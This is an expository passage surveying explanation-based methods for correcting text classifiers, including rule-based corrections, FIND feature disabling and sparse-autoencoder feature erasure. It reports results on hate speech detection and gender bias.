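Recent work on hate speech still uses document-level annotations. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains BERT's attention weights to match the words that annotators marked. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) adds an explanation term to the loss, but only for posts whose true label is harmful, so the term never directly trains the classifier to ignore a group name in a harmless post.

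A reviewer can also find a word in one document and correct it everywhere. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe such an experiment with LIME and the newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. Crowd workers read the explanations of ten predictions and marked words that should not have scored high. A program deleted these words from all the training messages and retrained the classifier. After each of three rounds, the classifier did better on text from other sources.

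### Turning one correction into a rule about context

In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried corrections that apply to more than one document but not to every use of a word. The reviewer reads a single explanation and describes the problem as a rule. For example, a classifier gave "distressing" too low a score in "They prove more distressing than attractive" and labelled the sentence positive. The reviewer's rule sets a higher target score for a negative word that comes just before "than" and a positive word. A program then finds sentences that fit the rule, such as one with "more depressing than entertaining", and sets the same target in them.

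The targets are again 0 and 1, but a rule can also set a target for the interaction between two words. The interaction is the change in one word's score when the program masks the other. In the example with "vermin", deleting the group name lowers the probability by 0.6 when "vermin" is present and by 0 when "vermin" is masked, so the interaction is 0.6. A reviewer could ask for a low score for the group name in posts that only mention the group and a high interaction between the name and the insult, but couldn't express both with a single target for the name.

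In one experiment, annotators spent 80 minutes adapting a classifier trained on HatEval to posts from Gab. They wrote 34 rules, which exactly matched 329 posts and labeled about 75% of them correctly. BERT-Large's F1 score on Gab rose from 31.4% to 46.1%. The best alternative with the same annotation time reached 43.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Yao and colleagues also added up how far the false positive rate for each group name was from the overall rate. For BERT-Large, this sum fell from 124.3 to 15.3. For RoBERTa, it rose from 61.6 to 97.8, although the F1 score improved. When they used only the target scores, without the assigned labels, the sum for RoBERTa fell to 15.9, but the F1 score improved less.

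### Disabling learned features with FIND

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, let people correct parts of the network instead of words. They were concerned that many small corrections to single predictions could add up to a worse classifier. Their main experiments used convolutional networks with 30 learned features, each of which responds to certain phrases of two, three or four words. The procedure works as follows:

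1. A program collects the phrases in the training data that activate each feature most and shows them as a word cloud, with stronger phrases in larger type.
2. Ten crowd workers say which label the phrases suggest, if any.
3. If the majority disagrees with the label that the network uses the feature for, the program disables the feature.
4. The program retrains only the last layer on the original data.

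The probabilities of the labels are then

$$\mathbf p=\operatorname{softmax}\bigl((\mathbf W\odot\mathbf Q)\,\mathbf f+\mathbf b\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf f$ contains the values of the features, $\mathbf W$ their weights for each label and $\mathbf b$ a constant for each label. The matrix $\mathbf Q$ consists of ones, except for a column of zeros for each disabled feature. The symbol $\odot$ means that each weight is multiplied by the matching entry of $\mathbf Q$.

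The first experiment tested whether people can judge features from word clouds. Workers rated the features of a restaurant-review classifier, which were then split by rating into three groups of ten. Disabling the best-rated group lowered the classifier's average F1 score from 0.732 to 0.676, disabling the middle group lowered it to 0.710, and disabling the worst-rated group raised it to 0.743. For a classifier of product categories, disabling the worst-rated group slightly lowered the score, from 0.829 to 0.821, so even those features contained some useful information.

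The second experiment was an attempt to reduce gender bias in two classifiers, one that told surgeons from nurses by their biographies and one that detected abusive tweets. Each gap in the table is the absolute difference between the error rate for texts that mention men and the overall error rate, plus the same difference for texts that mention women.

| Classifier and who chose the features | Features disabled | F1 | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
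|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, original | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Occupations, crowd workers | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Occupations, one strict annotator | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive tweets, original | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive tweets, crowd workers | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Abusive tweets, one strict annotator | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

For abusive tweets, the crowd workers' choices increased the bias. Many features responded to abusive phrases about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the workers kept these features because the phrases are abusive. The strict annotator disabled every feature that involved gender words, which reduced the bias but lowered F1 by four percentage points. Reviewers face the same choice with group names, because the unwanted cue and the valid evidence for the label occur together.

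The third experiment tested classifiers on text from new sources. One classifier labeled messages as being about Christianity or atheism, and many of its top words for atheism were people's names. After crowd workers disabled about 14 of its features, its F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the original type of message but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages. A sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews gained less than 0.01 on reviews of other products.

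The method is harder to apply to larger networks. BERT has 768 features before its last layer, and a single feature can respond to several unrelated patterns, some useful and some harmful. Word clouds were also less reliable for LSTMs. When Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested LSTMs on restaurant reviews, disabling the middle group of features did more damage than disabling the best-rated group.

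### Newer methods for disabling features

Sparse autoencoders address the problem of mixed features by splitting a network's activity into many more features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects these features and sets unwanted ones to zero. In a common test, the classifier is trained on biographies in which gender perfectly predicts occupation. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), a corrected classifier identified the occupation in 88.5% of cases on balanced data, and its output matched the person's gender in 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

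In that experiment, a program chose the features, so the results show what disabling features can achieve but not whether a reviewer would find the right ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) returned to choosing gender-related features by hand in the same kind of test.

In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) instead build inspectable features into the classifier. Small added modules turn the activity of several layers into "concepts", which the prediction depends on. After training, a language model helps name each concept from the phrases that activate it. A reviewer can then switch a concept off without retraining the underlying language model. The classifier performed almost as well as an ordinary one on toxic comments, but its F1 score was lower on emotions. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that a generated name can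 sound convincing even if the evidence for it is weak.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious before the classifier was retrained. The tasks used images instead of text.
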